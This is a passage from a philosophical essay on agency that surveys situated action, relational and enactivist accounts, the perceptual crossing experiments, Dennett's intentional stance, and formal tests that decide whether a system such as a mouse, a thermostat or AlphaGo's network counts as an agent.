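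The anthropologist Lucy Suchman applied a similar approach to plans. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) she criticised the view, then common in artificial intelligence, that to act is to carry out a plan. In her example, a canoeist above a set of rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then work hard to the right. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the currents and falls back on trained skill. The plan is useful because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill. For Suchman, a plan is a resource for preparing for an action and accounting for it afterwards, but it does not determine the action's course in detail.

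Suchman also filmed pairs of people using an unfamiliar photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a stored plan for each job and used the few events it could register, such as button presses, to track the users' progress. It could not detect their talk or puzzled looks. When a mistaken action produced an event that fitted the plan, the display moved on to the next instruction, and the users took this to mean they had acted correctly.

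The study is good evidence that having a plan is not enough for competent action with others, but it is weaker evidence against internal structure in general, because the canoeist's skill is also internal. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that a program working with internal symbols can also respond to its circumstances. A planner can, for example, revise its plan at every bend in the river.

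### Whether agency belongs to relations

Burkitt (2016), in *Relational agency*, leaves much less room than Mead, Goffman and Suchman do for agents who exist before a given exchange begins. He argues against the sociologist Margaret Archer, who holds that social structure, such as a society's jobs and roles, predates the people who enter it and has causal powers of its own. In her account, people respond to structure through reflexivity, a power of their own that they exercise in a private inner conversation about what they care about and what to do.

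Burkitt objects that on this picture people relate to structure and hardly ever to one another. He also thinks it ranks people unfairly. Archer wrote of those whose inner conversations are poorly developed that "they make no difference", as if someone who lives by feeling and habit had no effect on anyone. Burkitt defines agency more widely, as people producing effects on the world and on each other through their connections and joint actions, whether or not they reflect. He calls these people "interactants". In his view, agency is constituted within relations, rather than being something people already have that relations merely help or hinder.

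Burkitt's main example comes from Simon Duncan's interviews with 29 women in Britain who lived apart from their partners. Archer had linked this arrangement with self-contained, independent thinkers. Duncan found that some of the women wanted to move in with their partners but couldn't, because of housing costs, visas or a disapproving family. Others valued their independence, yet often felt selfish about it and ended up doing chores for their male partners. A third group feared for their children or had suffered in earlier relationships, and kept their partners at a distance so that the relationships could continue. Burkitt concludes that the women made their choices from within their ties to others.

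They evidently did, but Archer could agree, since a woman who does her partner's washing out of guilt may have thought hard about the relationship first. Burkitt also points out that he could not give a lecture without quiet students, cleaners and workers at a power station. But he could not give it without oxygen either, and no one thinks oxygen is part of his agency. These examples show that people depend on others to act, but the claim that relations constitute agency gets most of its support from the wide definition, which already refers to people's effects through their connections.

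Archer insists that we can have non-social relations with non-social reality. A climber alone on a rock face, choosing the next hold, seems to be a clear case. Burkitt answers that people draw their capacities from social activity and meet nature through a social world, so other people taught the climber and made the rope. This is true, but it only explains where the climber's agency came from. Burkitt also describes interactants as having mixed feelings and unspoken dialogues with absent people, which a record of their exchanges would often miss.

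### Participatory sense-making

Enactivists, who explain the mind through a living body's active engagement with its surroundings, have a more precise account of what an interaction might add to the people in it. In their classic example, described in *Carving Up Participation* (2022), two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and so on. Each wants only to get past, but their attempts to do so prolong the encounter.

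*Participatory sense-making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) argues that an interaction can in this way take on a form of autonomy. Enactivists call a network of processes autonomous when the processes sustain one another, as the chemical reactions in a living cell do. *Situated Agency* (McGann, 2014) explains that every process in the network must depend on at least one other and support at least one other. In the corridor, each person's step prompts the other's. De Jaegher and Di Paolo use "participatory sense-making" to mean what happens when people generate and change meaning through such a process. The participants must also remain autonomous themselves, so if one picked the other up and carried him aside, the social interaction would end.

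McGann concludes that agency happens in situations and not in individuals, though he adds that the situations must contain agents. He reports Hanne De Jaegher and Tom Froese's view that interaction transforms individual agency, because people can form some intentions and learn some skills only together. But they decline to call the interaction itself an agent, since we don't normally think of interactions as having a perspective. This seems right, because when two people in a corridor keep stepping into each other's way, the interaction continues even though both want it to stop and it has no goal of continuing.

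In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) distinguish three roles that interaction can play in social understanding: it can be the context for it, enable it, or constitute it. They count something as constitutive if it is present at the same time as the phenomenon and is part of the processes that produce it. For example, growing up among talkative relatives enables a conversation thirty years later, whereas the other person's replies are part of the conversation. Their main experimental evidence for the constitutive role is a study of two people looking for each other by touch.

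### Finding a partner on a line

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, reduced a meeting between two people to almost nothing. Ten pairs took part. The members of each pair sat blindfolded in separate rooms, with one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a tactile pad. The mouse moved a sensor, 4 pixels wide, along a line of 600 pixels whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the sensor crossed an object, the pad tapped the finger, and every tap felt the same. Each person could meet three things:

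- the partner's sensor, in which case both people felt a tap
- a decoy that stayed 50 pixels from the partner's sensor and copied its every movement, in which case only the person who touched it felt a tap
- a fixed object that the partner could not feel

*Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (2022) compares touching the partner's sensor to two people looking each other in the eye, and touching the decoy to looking at someone who is looking away. Participants had to click the mouse whenever they judged they had met their partner. They knew there would be a moving object, but not that it copied their partner.

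Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, assign each click to the source of the taps felt in the two seconds before it.

| | Partner's sensor | Decoy | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of taps | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to taps | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

People clicked almost three times as often for their partner as for the decoy, which looks like recognition. But they also met their partner much more often. The ratio of correct clicks to decoy clicks is the product of how often people met each object and how readily they clicked when they did:

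66/23 ≈ (52/15) × (1.26/1.51), or about 2.9 ≈ 3.5 × 0.83.

How often partners met fully explains their success. Per contact, people were no more likely to click for a partner than for a decoy, although they could tell both from the fixed object.

The meetings were frequent because people exploring by touch turn back when they feel a tap, to find the object again. If Alice's sensor meets Bob's, both feel a tap, turn back, and meet again. If Alice touches Bob's decoy instead, she turns back, but Bob feels nothing and moves on, taking the decoy with him. Encounters between the two sensors therefore last, while encounters with decoys tend not to. Lenay and Stewart call the lasting encounter an attractor, a state toward which the joint movement tends. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka modelled the task with simulated agents in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, and later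 researchers cite their work in support of this explanation.

People seem to have clicked when they felt many taps from something that didn't stay in one place. This rule alone can't distinguish the partner from the decoy. If Bob happens to be moving back and forth over an object 50 pixels away from Alice, his decoy may move back and forth over her, and she will probably click. The rule usually works because, when both people are searching, whatever keeps coming back is likely to be the partner.

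### Later versions of the experiment

Lenay and Stewart then gave each object its own sound, either a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell. After each two-minute session, twenty people had to say which sound belonged to their partner. They were right 77.5 per cent of the time overall and 85 per cent of the time in the last of four sessions. Someone who had identified only the fixed object would be right half the time by guessing between the other two. So individuals can learn to use what the interaction provides. But Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) point out in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* that a participant could succeed just by noticing which of the two moving objects' sounds came up more often.

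Froese and colleagues used identical touches again but changed the task. They told 17 pairs to work as teams and help each other, and allowed each player one click in each of 15 one-minute trials. The median player's clicks were 92 per cent accurate. Contact with the partner led to a click 1.17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.65 per cent for the decoy and 0.20 per cent for the fixed object. Players still met their partners nearly six times as often as the decoys, so frequent meetings again accounted for most of their success. But they were also nearly twice as likely to click after touching a partner as after touching a decoy, which was not true of players in the original study.

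The researchers argue that this recognition was shared. Both players clicked correctly in 131 of the 255 trials, and only one did in 76. But players succeeded about 66 per cent of the time, so even if their successes had been independent, both would have succeeded in about 112 trials and exactly one in about 114. Differences in skill between teams could explain some of the excess of joint successes. The players' reports of their experience are more interesting. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their awareness of the other's presence at 3.11 on average when both clicked correctly and 2.75 when only the player giving the rating did. Ratings for wrong clicks averaged 2.89, no lower than for these lone successes. Players also took turns more in the ten seconds before a click when both went on to succeed. *The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020), a later study in the same series, also links clear awareness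 to mutual rather than one-sided recognition.

The failure to tell a partner from a decoy has also recurred. *A Minimal Turing Test* (2020) describes an experiment in which people met either another person or a computer program and had to decide which. They could not consciously tell a human partner from a shadow, but the probability of a new contact within half a second of a crossing depended on which kind of agent was there.

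### Causing, enabling and constituting

Critics accept these results but deny that they show interaction constituting anything. Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, argue that participants in the original experiment relied on the simple rule that anything that moves is the other person. They applied this rule in the same way to partner and decoy, so real interaction played no part in how they formed a judgement and only gave them more occasions on which the judgement was true. Michael and Overgaard (2012) call this role scaffolding in an earlier paper, *Interaction and social cognition*.

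To show that helping people succeed is not enough, Overgaard and Michael imagine a device that shocks participants whenever they stray from their partner. This would also raise the share of correct clicks, but nobody would call the shocks part of anyone's social understanding. The comparison works against the claim about judgements, but it is less fair to the experiment as a whole, because the device would have to be given both people's locations, whereas Alice and Bob stay together through their own sensing and moving. The role of the interaction therefore depends on what is being explained, since it looks like a cause of Alice's correct judgement that Bob is there but is part of the pair's finding each other.

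Overgaard and Michael concede more about the version with sounds than Froese and colleagues claim for it. They think that interaction does seem to be a constitutive element there, but only together with whatever each person does with the sounds. The cooperative version answers their original complaint better, since clicks did depend on whether the contact was mutual. But it doesn't settle the question, because turn-taking may have given each player a clearer signal, which each then detected individually. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, argues that the enactivists' division into contextual, enabling and constitutive roles is unclear to begin with, and Schönherr (2016) also rejects the constitutive claim.

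In *Enactivism is not interactionism*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2013) reply that other critics have mistaken their claim about some forms of social understanding for a claim about all of them. They hold that at least some forms require interactive factors, so reading other minds can't explain all social understanding. They never held that interaction explains all of it or that individual abilities don't matter, and they even criticise sociologists of interaction for neglecting individual cognition.

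This makes their position more plausible but less useful for grounding agency externally. They define social interaction as a coupling between two or more autonomous agents who regulate it together. Such an interaction can change what its participants are able to do, but it can't be what makes them agents, because the interaction requires agents to begin with. Enactivists instead explain the agency of the simplest agents by how an organism maintains itself.

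An interactionist might accept the circle and say that two parties become agents together, as two people become spouses together. But spouses are people before they marry, so the interactionist still has to say what the parties to the first exchange were. Mead had an answer. In his example, two hostile dogs have a conversation of gestures, though neither has a self. This plausibly explains how selves arose from something simpler, but it doesn't explain the dogs' own agency, because they were already preparing to attack before the exchange began.

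### Treating chatbots as agents

A different kind of interactionist says that being an agent depends on how others treat you. Timaite and Castelle (2025) defend this view for artificial intelligence in *Agents without Agency*. They see agency as something that one party attributes to another in a social setting, and the attribution can vary with the observer and the context. They reject the idea that a model has more or less agency as a property of its own.

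In a 2024 study by the sociologists Fabian Anicker and Flaßhoff, people conversed with chatbots built on large language models and then filled in a questionnaire. Some participants regarded the chatbot as an agent and others did not. Conversation alone therefore does not lead everyone to treat a system as an agent, even among people who share a language and culture. Anicker, Flaßhoff and their colleague Marcinkowski proposed that sociologists study when people begin to treat AI systems as agents that can answer for what they do, instead of asking what agency really is. They call this process the social licensing of agency.

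Timaite and Castelle think it matters a great deal who gets the licence, because if the public comes to see a model as an agent, blame for what it does may shift away from the company that built it. They draw on Suchman, who made a related argument about autonomous weapons with Jutta Weber in 2016. Suchman and Weber treated agency as an effect of practices that join people and machines or distinguish them from each other, and denied that autonomy is an intrinsic capacity of either.

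The questionnaire results show that people's attributions of agency differ, but they do not settle whether agency itself differs with them. Concluding that it does would take the same step from detecting agency to constituting it that caused trouble for behaviourism. If attribution were all there was to agency, neither of two users who disagreed about a chatbot could be mistaken. That is tolerable for a social status that a community can grant or withhold, such as being answerable in court, but much harder to accept for the ability to act. Enslaved people planned and carried out escapes even though slave-owning societies denied them many of the rights and much of the standing of agents.

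## The intentional stance and tests for agency based on behaviour

Daniel Dennett also ties agency to the way an observer describes a system, but on his account the observer can be wrong. Anyone can treat a chatbot, a clam or a lectern as a rational agent, but whether doing so helps to predict its behaviour is a matter of fact. AI researchers have since turned the idea into formal tests, which use records of behaviour or experiments that change the effects of a system's actions. The tests differ on whether a thermostat counts as an agent.

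### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from a thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what a hot burner will do to a pot. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as intended. Most people can glance at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction will probably fail, and only the physical stance will help.

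Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores the design as well and treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its position and experience, and which desires. They then predict that the agent will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

Dennett's interpreter starts by assuming that an agent believes the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available. Someone who watched a friend load a gun should know that the gun is loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted friend. The interpreter also assumes that the agent wants survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. These defaults help with a problem that troubled analytical behaviourists, which is that behaviour shows what someone believes only given assumptions about what they want, and vice versa.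 Ann probably wants to stay dry, as most people do, so if she leaves her umbrella at home, she probably thinks that it won't rain.

Dennett holds that to be a believer is just to be reliably predictable by attributing beliefs and desires. This seems to make a lectern a believer, since we can predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett answers that the stance gives us no new predictions here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

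This answer seems to make belief depend on the predictor's ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They would find us as simple as engineers find thermostats, so this answer might imply that we have no beliefs from their point of view.

Dennett replies that the Martians could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, yet miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In another example, a woman answers the phone and asks her husband to pick up some wine on the way home, since he is bringing his boss to dinner. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian can reach the same prediction only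 by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and is amazed that the human did it without those calculations.

The reply shows that descriptions in terms of belief and desire capture facts that a particle-by-particle forecast leaves out. It doesn't show that having beliefs consists in fitting such a description, because a realist about inner beliefs would expect the same pattern. It also doesn't make agency a matter of opinion. Dennett says that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is perfectly objective. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) nevertheless concludes from his work that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent.

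### Whether the patterns are real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Some of the dots are then flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the exceptions usually takes fewer.

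If a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

Specifying which dots are wrong takes about 73 bits when one in a hundred is wrong, 730 when a quarter are, and all 900 when half are, at which point the bars have vanished. So a pattern can be real and still produce many errors, which matters to Dennett because people are forgetful and sometimes irrational.

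Many patterns meet the criterion, and philosophers still debate it. McAllister's (2026) chapter in a book on Dennett's idea is titled *Is any pattern nonreal?* In one sense the answer is clearly yes. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one in a thousand of all possible 900-dot pictures can be compressed by more than ten bits. But Dennett accepts that the same data may contain several real patterns, and even that two different sets of beliefs and desires may fit one person equally well.

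Dennett gives an example from the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. An engineer could in principle build a computer from moving groups of cells, roughly ten trillion cells in all, and program it to play chess against itself. Conway's single rule predicts every cell perfectly, and nothing in the grid is hidden. Yet an observer who realises that the cells are playing chess can guess the next move in her head, instead of updating trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times. So the intentional pattern is there even for someone who knows all the grid's physics.

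Some readers of a draft thought Dennett was saying that beliefs have no causal power. He replied with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would differ in its power to draw a crowd between New York and Tokyo. What passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's colour or lettering does. Dennett holds that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a cause.

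### How much Dennett concedes about the inside

Dennett is willing to attribute about half a dozen beliefs to a thermostat, but he calls it a degenerate case. Its states are about a boiler only because someone attached it to one. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It can now see whether people are shivering and understand them when they say how cold it is. It knows enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the inside more complicated and gives each internal state a larger role, until the device could hardly be used for anything else. If its surroundings change, its state changes to match. At that point, Dennett says, we can treat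 some of its states as representations of the world, because of their role in regulating its behaviour.

Dennett concedes that a versatile believer must have a rich internal organisation that responds to differences in its surroundings, but not that each belief must correspond to a distinct item in the head. Jerry Fodor thinks that the pattern in people's behaviour is real only if a matching pattern of sentence-like structures exists in the brain. Dennett treats Fodor's view as a separate empirical claim, which could be false even if the pattern in behaviour is real. In 1981 he expected some version of it to be correct, because a finite brain copes with an enormous range of situations and language is our only model of a system that can do this.

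By 1991 he preferred another explanation: putting thoughts into words makes them look more sharply divided than the underlying processes are. He illustrated this with more pictures of bars, this time starting with blurred bands of dots and repeatedly changing small groups of neighbouring dots to the colour of their majority. This produced crisp edges that he had never drawn. Someone who saw only the finished picture could easily think the bars had been drawn with sharp edges and then spoiled by noise.

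Dennett defines believers by their behavioural dispositions. Believers need some internal organisation to behave as they do, but that is a consequence of his definition and not part of it. He would therefore have to count anything with the right dispositions as a believer, however odd its mechanism.

The mechanism matters more when a system meets new circumstances. Commenting on jbkjr's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that arguments about dangerous AI involve predicting behaviour in situations no one has yet observed. Any success the intentional stance may have had so far does not explain why it should work in those situations. Shah thought that such predictions also need something else, such as details of the mechanism or of how AI systems learn. jbkjr agreed that a model meant to work in new settings should mirror the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, but still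 defined "agent" in terms of predictability.

### Comparing agents with devices

Dennett gave no procedure for deciding when the intentional stance does better than its rivals. Orseau, McGill and Legg supplied one in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal, assuming that the agent usually does what is best for that goal. They then calculate which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

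A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its curved path. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is easier to describe as an agent. It plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" is very short, whereas the device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "if the room is colder than the setting, heat", and the agent description, "keep the room close to the setting", are about equally simple.

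Orseau and colleagues tried the method on an object that moves up, down, left or right on a grid containing four coloured balloons. They allow an agent four possible goals, one for each balloon. It makes a best move with some fixed probability and otherwise errs, and since nobody knows how often it errs, they average over every possible error rate. Suppose that exactly one of the four moves is best at each step, and that the object makes the best move *n* times in *T* steps. The probability of the record, given goal *u*, is then

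*P*(record | *u*) = (1/3)ᵀ⁻ⁿ × 1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *n*)],

where C(*T*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* steps out of *T*. The agent likelihood *A* is the average of this figure over the four goals.

A device responds only to its context, which consists of what is directly in front of it and the last move it made. Here they average over all the ways in which a device might divide its choices among the four moves. If a context comes up *N* times and the object makes the four moves *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ times in it, that context contributes

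3! × *n*₁! *n*₂! *n*₃! *n*₄! / (*N* + 3)!

and multiplying the contributions of all the contexts gives the device likelihood *D*. If agents and devices are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | record) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

For example, suppose the object takes ten steps to the right along a corridor. The floor ahead is always empty, and each step is the single best move toward the magenta balloon.

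- With *T* = *n* = 10, the magenta goal gives the record a probability of 1/11. It is one of four goals, so *A* is at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.
- There is one context throughout, so *D* = 3! × 10!/13! = 6/1716, or 1/286.
- The probability of "agent" is therefore at least (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

This applies Dennett's idea of compression by comparing how much each description shortens the record of the same behaviour. Listing ten moves, each chosen from four options, takes 20 bits. The device description reduces this to 8.2 bits, and the agent description reduces it to 5.5.

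The result depends heavily on the set-up. With a hundred possible goals, only one of which fits, the probability of "agent" falls to about 0.2. If the balloon lies diagonally across an open room, two moves may be equally good at every step. The imagined agent chooses between them at random, so it would hardly ever walk ten steps in a straight line, and the probability drops below 0.03.

In the experiments themselves the verdicts were mostly clear.

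| Path of the object | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 1.00 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Toward one balloon, then toward the green one | 1.00 |
| 100 random moves | 0.08 |

An agent need not be efficient. The object that takes a slow route to the blue balloon still counts as one, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would be very unlikely to get there by reacting to what is in front of it. Orseau and colleagues had to allow agents to switch goals occasionally, because otherwise the device description would have fit the object that changed goals much better. Neither description fits the random path well, and it is classified as a device mainly because the test has no third option.

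The result for the object that turned at walls is less convincing. Orseau and colleagues note that the object seems less like an agent once we know the simple rule it follows, though one might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls". But their calculation never compared that rule with the goal of avoiding walls, because that goal was not among the four they allowed.

Orseau and colleagues also propose a general version that covers every device a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. But combining an agent's goal with a program that works out the best moves turns the agent into a device, so the agent description can be shorter only by the length of that planning program, which is the same for every agent. They suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. Agents would then face no penalty for the time they spend planning, and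 everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They call the resulting probability subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge, which makes it less objective than Dennett wanted his account to be.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a way to test whether a system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of its surroundings. The investigator starts with a model of the system's internal states and how inputs change them, then checks whether those states could serve as beliefs about the hidden surroundings and whether the outputs are the best choices given those beliefs and some goal. A system can pass even if physics predicts its behaviour better than this interpretation does. But the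 investigator has to know how the internal states change, so a record of inputs and outputs isn't enough.

### Changing what actions bring about

Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of the test that compares agents with devices. One is that it fails in very simple settings, where any description of the behaviour is already about as short as it can be. Their mouse, which can only go left or right to look for cheese, shows how serious this is. Suppose its two possible goals are the left square and the right square, and its context never changes. If it goes right *n* times in *T* trials, both the agent likelihood and the device likelihood equal

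1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *n*)],

so the probability of "agent" stays at exactly one half, however long anyone watches and whatever the mouse does.

Their other criticism is that a record of behaviour can look purposeful by accident, as with a rock that happens to fit a pipe. The corridor calculation supports this. If staying put is one of four things an object could do and blocking the pipe is one of four goals, ten moments of staying put give a probability of 0.87 for "agent", the same as ten steps along the corridor. The general version would probably avoid this mistake, since "stay put" is a very short program, but it could still go wrong on a more complicated coincidence.

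What the rock would do in other circumstances settles the matter. It would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to change its policy when its actions would have different effects. The mouse on the icy floor meets this requirement. If it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p*, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q*, then going right wins the cheese with probability

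*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = ½ + ½(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

With *p* = 0.75, this gives the earlier figures of 0.7 when *q* = 0.9 and 0.3 when *q* = 0.1. If the floor is made so slippery that *p* = 0.25 and *q* stays at 0.9, the figure also falls to 0.3, so the mouse should again go left.

To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues distinguish what happens in a single trial from the mechanisms that govern every trial. The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. Each has a mechanism variable that fixes how it depends on the others. These mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule for the choice, *p* for its position and *q* for getting the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in both *p* and *q*.

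This doesn't yet show what the mouse wants, since it might care about its position for its own sake. The experimenter therefore breaks the link between position and cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese at random wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse still adjusts to changes in it, so the cheese is the goal. Finally, the experimenter moves the mouse at random, regardless of what it chooses. If its decision rule then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because its choices made a difference. Kenton and colleagues label the choice a decision on this basis.

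The procedure provably finds the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions, such as that every agent always does what is best for its goals. It can go wrong when the assumptions fail. For example, if a person and a robot share a single goal, it treats them as one agent.

The same reasoning can reveal what a system is trying to influence. Critics worry that recommendation systems push users toward extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If so, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and then what the system learns to recommend. The system would still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

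If someone secretly moves the cheese, a mouse that keeps going to the right is no less of an agent, so the test applies only when the system is aware of the change. Awareness sounds like an internal state, but Kenton and colleagues explain it through repeated trials, in which the mouse experiences the new arrangement until its behaviour settles down. The test therefore still relies on observable behaviour, but failure is hard to interpret. A system that doesn't adapt may not be an agent, or it may have needed more trials or a clearer signal.

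### Systems that no longer learn

On this definition, thermostats and most trained policies that no longer learn count as agents only together with the process that created them. AlphaGo's network shows how far this departs from the earlier tests. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would still play to surround territory, and it would lose. Kenton and colleagues would therefore not count it as an agent by itself, although anyone playing it under the ordinary rules would be wise to assume that it wants to win. Orseau and colleagues give the network as an example of a system that strongly invites the intentional stance.

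Including the creation process makes agency depend on history. Two identical networks could have different origins, one produced by training and the other by a random number generator that happened to hit on the same numbers. They would play the same move in every position. But if the rules of the game had been different, training would have produced a different network, while the random number generator would have produced the same one. Only the trained network is therefore part of a larger system that counts as an agent. Skinner's account of purpose had a similar result for two pigeons with the same dispositions but different upbringings. A defender of external grounding can accept this, since an observer could record the training, but can no longer say that the agency of the network playing the game depends only on what it does or would do.

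Including the creator also makes the test easy to pass. A plumber who picked a rock to fit the pipe would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass the test, though only the plumber adapts. Kenton and colleagues consider it important that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But this seems to be a reason to attribute the thermostat's goal to its designers. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the investigator includes.

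The problem is smaller for systems that continue to adapt after training. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that large language models adjust their responses to the conversation without any change to their parameters. If a user explains that two buttons have swapped functions, such a model can switch to the other button. Its full policy already includes this adjustment, as does that of a mouse that learns by trial and error, so the model could pass the test without any reference to its training.

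Miehling and colleagues base their definition on that of Kenton and colleagues, and both exclude thermostats. But Miehling and colleagues add the condition that an agent must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. An experimenter can show that a system's choices change when the effects of its actions change. If agency also requires an internal representation of those effects, then the change in behaviour is evidence of agency but does not constitute it.

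## The case for defining agency by internal structure

If agency depends on what is inside a system, as Miehling and colleagues' requirement of a representation implies, then behaviour is only evidence of agency, the way a rash is evidence of measles. To defend this view, internalists need to show that a description of behaviour leaves out something that agency requires. The most influential attempt to show this concerns the word "because".

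### Acting for one reason and not another

In the 1950s many philosophers, influenced by Wittgenstein and Ryle, denied that reasons cause actions. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of the kneeling. The example comes from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, which gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning this consensus with a 1963 paper, later reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

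Davidson takes a reason to consist of two attitudes, favouring actions of some kind and believing that this action is of that kind. For example, a man comes home and flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. For Davidson, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one action under two descriptions, and the man's wish for light explains it only under the first.

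Suppose a man wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help, but he goes to the gym only to see his friends. His wish to lose weight is a reason for him to exercise, but it isn't the reason he does. Davidson argues that for him to exercise *because* he wants to lose weight, his desire and belief must cause him to exercise.

In another example, someone poisons Charles both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Both motives favour the same act, and Davidson points out that even the poisoner may be wrong about which one moved him.

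The philosopher A. I. Melden explained actions by their context. On his view, we understand why a driver raises his arm before a turn once we see the movement as signalling, given the rules of the road. Davidson replies that a driver approaching a turn can know that he ought to signal, and how, yet raise his arm for another reason, such as waving to a friend. The context shows that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason.

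Davidson's opponents also argued that a desire can't cause the action it explains, because the two are too closely tied by definition. Davidson replies that desires differ from solubility in this respect. A single test defines solubility, so "it dissolved because it was soluble" explains little. A desire also shows itself in feelings and in other actions, so no single action defines it. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that a desire is more than a set of dispositions, since Ryle already thought that a mental disposition could show itself in many ways.

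An externalist can distinguish one reason from another by what the agent would do in other circumstances. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* describes Amelie, who could see either Carol or Steve in Chicago but travels there only to see Carol. If Carol moved to Boston, Amelie would look up trains to Boston. If Steve left town, she would keep her ticket. No single response is decisive, because if Carol cancelled, Amelie might decide to see Steve after all, but her responses taken together can still be evidence for one reason over the other. Likewise, whether the poisoner would put the poison away if a doctor offered Charles a painless cure can help identify the poisoner's reason.

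Davidson could say that Amelie has these dispositions because of the reason she is acting on, so the dispositions are only evidence of that reason. How much this helps internalism depends on what causes are. On some theories, roughly, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Capraru points out that these theories make it hard to deny that reasons cause actions, since people generally wouldn't act as they do without their reasons. But an externalist could agree with Davidson that reasons cause actions in this sense and still hold that Amelie's wish to see Carol consists in her dispositions.

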